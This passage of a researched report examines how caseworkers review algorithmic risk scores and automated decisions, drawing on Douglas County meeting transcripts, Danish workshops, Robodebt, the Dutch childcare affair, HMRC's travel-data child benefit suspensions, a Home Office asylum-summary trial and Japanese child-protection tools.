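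The developers also decided in advance that 15% of people should be in profile I, 70% in profile II and 15% in profile III. They set the boundaries to match these shares, without checking whether the people in each profile had similar needs. About twice as many people as planned ended up in profile III.

This evidence does not show how many profiles were wrong, and the trait is so poorly defined that it is unclear what a correct profile would be. But if only 10% were wrong, and every override in 2014 corrected a wrong one, caseworkers would still have left about 94% of the errors in place. The government abolished the tool in 2019 after the Constitutional Court objected to its legal basis because the government, rather than parliament, had decided which data the tool could use.

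### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which child-protection teams discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. The recordings come from the randomised trial described earlier, so only some teams could see a risk score. The caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, which may have affected what they said.

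As in the other Colorado trial, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years. The chance of removal was below 5% for scores under 9, and 35% for a score of 20. Teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and reached a view. They then looked at the score and made a final decision. Green suggested that this order might protect people's own judgement, and in Douglas County it seems to have done so almost completely.

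Teams paid attention only to very high and very low scores. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were removed from home, which could have helped, but the teams discussed only the score. The tool did not recommend a decision and had no cutoff, so the teams had to decide for themselves when a score counted as advice.

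When an extreme score matched the team's view, team members noted the agreement and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone criticised a score that supported the team's decision. This resembles selective adherence, though there is no sign in the transcripts that stereotypes were behind it. Accepting supportive scores this way could let errors through. Caseworkers knew that a family with no history would get a low score however serious the new report was, but they used this only to explain scores they disagreed with.

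Caseworkers gave three kinds of reason for rejecting a score:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The tool gives too much weight to the past | A team dropped a case with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the earlier concerns |
| The tool gives too much weight to particular risks | A team attributed a high score to alcohol, but the parents had been sober for two weeks |
| The tool lacks context | A team thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a parent with whom the child did not stay overnight |

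Caseworkers in Allegheny County made similar complaints about their tool. Some of the reasons were clearly sound, because the Douglas County tool had no information about the new report. Others were guesses. For example, caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records, so a caseworker who dismissed a high score for that reason would have been mistaken.

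A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team had decided to drop a report of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a caseworker to point out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had decided to drop a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a single investigation.

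Two cases out of 207 would be about 1%, but the true rate is higher because some teams had no score. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant link between scores and decisions. But their sample is small, so their estimate is compatible with a 10-point increase in the score nearly doubling the odds of an investigation or cutting them by more than half.

The transcripts show that these caseworkers were not deferring to the tool, but leave open whether their decisions were right. The results may also be out of date, because the recordings began soon after the county introduced the tool, and the county has since updated it.

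### Danish caseworkers

Danish caseworkers said they wanted AI advice, but often to support decisions they already had in mind. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021), Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop in October 2019 with about 35 caseworkers, nine or ten of whom had worked in job centres. The caseworkers discussed a fictional unemployed woman with arthritis and signs of depression, and voted on what an algorithm should be allowed to do in her case.

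| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to start with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move her to a less demanding internship | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Managers have to approve the cost of medical records, and caseworkers thought an algorithm's recommendation would help them get approval. They also thought it would help them persuade an unemployed person to accept a particular internship. Both uses assume that the algorithm agrees with the caseworker. If it advised against requesting records, a manager could cite that advice when refusing the money.

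Follow-up interviews showed why a caseworker might reject even a recommendation that seemed routine. Nine people at the workshop were willing to let an algorithm decide whether to request medical records. But caseworkers later explained that some people see such a request as a breach of trust, so asking too early can damage the relationship. One caseworker, who had recently met a client about to leave a psychiatric hospital, did not think requesting the records was necessarily the right step. In a count of overrides, a decision to wait for the right moment would appear as disagreement with the tool.

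The Danish workshop used imaginary tools, so it can't show how these caseworkers would respond to a real recommendation. Denmark also had a real tool that predicted long-term unemployment. Flügge and colleagues observed that caseworkers struggled to understand its predictions and were unsure how valuable they were. Like the Douglas County teams, they didn't clearly know what to do with the predictions they received.

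### What review and overrides cost

An official's review takes time even when it changes nothing. Teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each report, ranging from 1 to 40 minutes. On average, they spent 3.06 minutes on the family's history, 4.51 on the new report and 2.84 on the first discussion. That left about 1.7 minutes for everything else, including looking at the score if there was one. Teams therefore looked at scores quickly and spent most of their time forming a view to compare them with. If five people attend, as in the other Colorado trial, a 12-minute discussion takes an hour of staff time.

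In the earlier example, a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and staff make 50 overrides that reduce the errors to 90. If they spend five minutes reviewing each case, the review takes about 83 hours, or 8.3 hours per error avoided. If each override also takes 20 minutes for a written reason and a supervisor's approval, the total rises to 100 hours, or 10 hours per error avoided.

Whether ten hours is worth spending depends on the error. It is little time to spend keeping a child safe, but a lot to spend correcting a benefit payment by a few euros. Staff who override at random would spend the same 100 hours and add about 40 errors.

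An agency can reduce the staff time per error avoided by choosing which cases to review. Suppose staff can identify the 200 cases where the tool is most likely to be wrong, and reviewing only those avoids eight errors instead of ten. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 17 hours, or 2.1 hours per error avoided. Choosing the right 200 is difficult. For example, a low score for a family with no records might deserve more attention than one based on a long history.

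Requiring written reasons or approval for an override takes time and may also discourage overrides. Like a limit on the number of overrides, these requirements reduce errors only if they mainly deter harmful overrides, or if writing a reason makes officials reconsider. Requiring reasons may still be worthwhile because it lets an applicant or an auditor see why the official disagreed with the recommendation.

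If review also delays all 1,000 decisions by one day, applicants wait a combined 100 days for each error avoided. That may be acceptable if a wrongful refusal would leave somebody without money for months. An agency that worries mainly about wrongful refusals could avoid much of the delay by paying recommended grants at once and having staff review only the recommended refusals.

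## Official inquiries, audits and pilots

Inquiries and audits examine decisions that cost people money or put them in danger, and can often establish what happened in more detail than an outside researcher could. Four facts matter most for judging human review: whether an official saw the case before the harm, what that official could see, whether the official could disagree, and how the error came to light. Three welfare benefit scandals differ on the first three of these facts.

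| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Child Benefit, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an official see the case first? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| What could the official see? | Very little, as software ran most of the process | The application, but not why the model had selected it | A travel record, but usually not whether the parent was working in the UK |
| Could the official disagree? | Hardly ever | Yes, in principle | To some extent, within written guidance |
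| Who exposed the error? | Activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid lawyers | Parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament | Claimants, members of parliament and journalists |

Only the Dutch tax authority used a risk model. The Australian and British agencies compared one database with another, but for staff, reviewing a database match is much the same task as reviewing a risk score.

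### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme compared the income people had reported with tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods, so the department divided the recorded income evenly among the fortnights in each period, a method called income averaging.

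Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives $1,000 per fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If every dollar earned reduces the benefit by 50 cents, she appears to owe 13 × $500 = $6,500, although a caseworker with her payslips could see that she owes nothing.

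Few caseworkers had the chance to review Robodebt's decisions. Information Age reports that the department automated its existing procedure to start as many debt cases in a week as it usually did in a year. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called the removal of human intervention a key factor in the harm. It also found that the software had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence of what can happen without human review, but it provides little evidence of how well officials review automated decisions.

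People noticed the robodebt error early. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, as AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports. The inquiry also heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, according to AAP. Those officials could have stopped the whole scheme, whereas a caseworker could only correct one debt at a time.

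Bringing back caseworkers would not have been enough to prevent errors if their instructions had told them to accept averaged income as proof of a debt. The Conversation describes a change to those instructions that required compliance staff to seek "additional proof".

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Officials at the Dutch tax authority checked the applications that its risk model had selected, but Amnesty International found that they were not told why the model had given an application a high score. They could have concluded from the file that the model's warning was unfounded, but many families lost their benefits because officials concluded that it was justified.

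This is the closest of the three scandals to automation bias, but officials following the model was only part of the problem. The tax authority also applied the law so strictly that a small mistake, such as an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, could cost a family the whole year's benefit. Even an official who reviewed such a case correctly would have demanded thousands of euros. The authority also investigated many parents because it suspected their childminding agency, whatever the model's score. Without a count of the selected applications that officials cleared, nobody can calculate an override rate or say how much of the harm better review would have prevented.

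### British families who had supposedly left

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad generally lose it, but some don't tell HMRC they have gone. In a 2024 HMRC pilot, the Home Office compared claimants with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains how the checks by staff changed between the pilot and the first rollout.

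In the pilot, experienced staff looked up each match in the payroll tax system. If the parent still seemed to be working in the UK, they dropped the case. This removed 527 of 4,183 matches, or 13%. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 families and asked them for evidence that they lived in the UK. It eventually found 61% of these families ineligible, so even with the check, it had suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families.

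HMRC planned to use experienced staff for the August 2025 rollout as well, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check requires judgement, for example about gaps in pay or international employers, and HMRC thought it too complicated for temporary staff. A workshop of operational and policy staff had therefore moved the check to the end of the process, after HMRC had suspended the payments. No one formally assessed the risks.

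HMRC told the auditors that staff made each suspension by hand, following guidance and taking account of other circumstances. But staff had little information that could have contradicted the match. The passenger data included people who had booked a flight and not taken it. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes one such parent, Sharna Vincent, whose family cancelled a trip to Portugal in October 2023 because of a serious illness. She received HMRC's letter two years later. The data also left out ferries, trains and the land border with Ireland, so a parent who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin could appear never to have returned.

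For most of these errors, the evidence against the match was in a system that staff no longer checked first, so they don't fit the definition of automation bias. But in a few cases, a caseworker could have spotted the error by comparing two dates, because the child was born after the parent's supposed absence.

### How many families HMRC wrongly suspended

Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gave the figure that many people remember. The later official count is lower. In a letter to Parliament, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported these figures for about 23,800 cases:

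| End of month | Confirmed eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible, as a share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

About 61% of the families whose cases HMRC had closed by July were therefore entitled to the money. In Northern Ireland, 90% were (744 out of 826). The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a much smaller total, reporting that HMRC suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants. That count seems to leave out 5,327 families whom HMRC cleared when it brought back a simpler payroll check in the autumn.

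HMRC may have misclassified people in both the eligible and ineligible groups. It let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some of those it cleared may have left the country. It also stopped the benefit of people who did not reply, some of whom may have been entitled to it. The number of families classed as ineligible fell from 9,600 to 9,300 between February and July, partly because people asked HMRC to reconsider.

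The table also shows why an agency should be careful with early error rates. In December, 92% of the closed cases were wrong suspensions, mainly because entitled families had an urgent reason to reply and most of the others did not. This made the travel data look far worse than it was.

The payroll check could have prevented many of the wrong suspensions, but probably not most. The simpler version cleared 5,327 families, about 38% of those eligible, but it was more generous to claimants than the check in the pilot. If the pilot check had again removed 13% of the matches, it would have spared about 3,000 families.

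HMRC learned of the problem from the families. Calls about the exercise rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October, and members of parliament and journalists began asking questions. HMRC's figures for complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, and it had no targets for how claimants were treated. HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October.

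When HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, it restored the payroll check and gave families a month to reply before suspending payments. According to Marks, almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases involved ineligible families. The rest had been wrongly matched, but most of them should now only have to answer a letter rather than lose their payments. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new cases by then, so the final share of ineligible families may be quite different, as it was in the first rollout.

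HMRC's pilot can't show how many of the 527 parents whom staff removed had moved abroad. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Universal Credit, is considering using the same travel data, according to the National Audit Office. The department could learn much more about its staff's decisions than HMRC did if it recorded which matches they rejected before contacting the claimant, and also followed up a sample of those.

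### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office has tested a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster. Technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that they judged inaccurate or incomplete.

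The 9% is therefore an error rate for the tool. It does not measure how well caseworkers detect errors, since they never saw the faulty summaries. The Home Office could have tested this by giving those summaries to caseworkers who did not know the cases, without using their answers for real decisions. If each of the 334 cases logged by the test group had one summary, there were about 33 faulty summaries, enough for a rough estimate.

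The specialists may have missed some errors. Byline Times (2025) cites a report by the news site Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them incorrect information. That figure isn't in the official evaluation, and the share of summaries with errors could be lower than half, because a caseworker who found one error in 20 summaries would count. In the survey used for the evaluation, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people responded, so this is about six people.

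A review of a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but only about a version of the tool from which specialists had already removed the known errors. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people often misjudge what influenced them.

A summary can affect an asylum decision by leaving something out, but counting overrides would not detect this, because the summary does not recommend granting or refusing asylum. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, stresses that the Home Office's tools create new text for the caseworker instead of just organising the existing evidence. Suppose an applicant mentions on page 37 that the police threatened her brother, and the summary omits it. The caseworker can discover the omission only by reading the transcript,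 and the summary in the pilot gave no page references to help. If caseworkers save time by reading the transcript less closely, they will notice fewer omissions.

The tool went into regular use in April 2026. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Alex Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. He also described an inbox for reporting errors in a related search tool, and said the Home Office was setting up similar arrangements for the summaries. He did not say that specialists would keep reading each summary before a caseworker sees it. Norris had confirmed the 9% error rate to Parliament a week earlier. If that rate still holds and nobody screens the summaries, about 9% of those that reach caseworkers will be faulty.

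### Two Japanese child-protection tools

Japan's Children and Families Agency asked officials to assess a tool before using it. It was meant to help child consultation centres decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. Staff would answer 91 questions about a case, and the software, trained on about 5,000 records, would return scores from 0 to 100. Newspapers reported in March 2025 that the agency had spent about 1 billion yen on the tool and shelved it because 60% of its results were errors.

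That is not quite what the test measured. Kishimoto and Kudo (2025), in *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment*, explain that ten local authorities ran 100 past cases through the tool and asked senior staff what they thought of the custody scores:

| Senior staff's view of the score | Cases |
|---|---|
| Too low | 41 |
| Too high | 13 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 |
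| No objection | 38 |

The senior staff objected to 62 scores, but nobody checked whether the children had come to harm. Since the cases came from their own centres, some of these officials may have known what colleagues had decided at the time. Still, they had a good reason to distrust the scores. Staff could record only whether something was present, such as an injury, and not how severe it was. According to an agency source quoted in the press, important items such as weight loss were missing.

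If the senior staff were right where they disagreed with the tool, a caseworker who followed it would more often have left a child in danger than removed one needlessly. The agency concluded that centres were unlikely to use the tool and that it could lead them to wrong decisions, and postponed its release before it could affect any child.

The agency still intends to use AI. It planned to use software to transcribe and summarise interviews and phone calls, and in January 2026 the Children and Families Agency's *Notice of Procurement (Goods & Services)* (2026) invited bids for work that includes launching nationwide AI tools for the centres.

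Many people confused this tool with a different one in Mie Prefecture, where a four-year-old girl died in May 2023. A nursery had reported possible abuse in February 2022. The child consultation centre decided not to take her into custody, because her bruises were slight and her mother seemed willing to cooperate. News reports emphasised the AI tool's "protection rate" of 39%, which made it look as though staff had left the girl at home because they trusted the software.

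Kishimoto and Kudo show that staff in fact decided first and got the 39% figure the next day. The figure meant that staff had taken children into custody in 39% of similar past cases, so it described earlier decisions rather than the girl's chance of being harmed. It was also more than a year old when she died, because the centre had not met the family again and so never updated it. Mie Prefecture's review committee (2024) found that staff had hardly used the AI's results in their decision. There was no sign in the login records that the caseworker or a supervisor had looked at the results that day.

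The committee recommended using the tool more, and in response the prefecture told staff to check the tool's risk assessments. This is unlikely to have saved the girl. The head of the centre said the tool's figure of 39% had seemed about right to the specialists at the time, so seeing it a day earlier would probably have confirmed their decision.

### Errors that never reach an inquiry

These cases need different remedies. Training in automation bias might have helped Dutch officials who had the file and still accepted the warning. It would have done little for HMRC's temporary staff, who lacked the payroll records they needed, and nothing for the many Australians whose debts no caseworker checked.

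Even a complete set of inquiries could not show how often officials fail to correct wrong recommendations. Suppose two agencies each receive 1,000 wrong recommendations, and staff correct 900 at the first and 100 at the second. If one in ten of the remaining errors leads to a complaint that an inquiry examines, investigators will read 10 files from the first agency and 90 from the second, all involving errors that staff did not correct. To work out how often staff at either agency fail, investigators would also need to know how many errors staff corrected, and agencies seldom record that.

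Harmful overrides are probably missing from these inquiries too. When an official rejects a sound recommendation and somebody suffers, the case may look like an ordinary mistake, which an inquiry into AI will not cover. The opposite happened in Mie, where the press blamed software that staff had not consulted.

Pilots avoid this bias because they also count cases that went well, but they have other biases. The Home Office chose units for its asylum pilot partly because they were available, few of the staff answered its surveys, and the department was evaluating its own tool. Agencies also usually watch a pilot more closely, and give it better staff, than the service that follows. A cross-government board backed HMRC's rollout based on results that experienced staff had helped to produce. HMRC did not tell the board that it was planning to move the check those staff had carried out.
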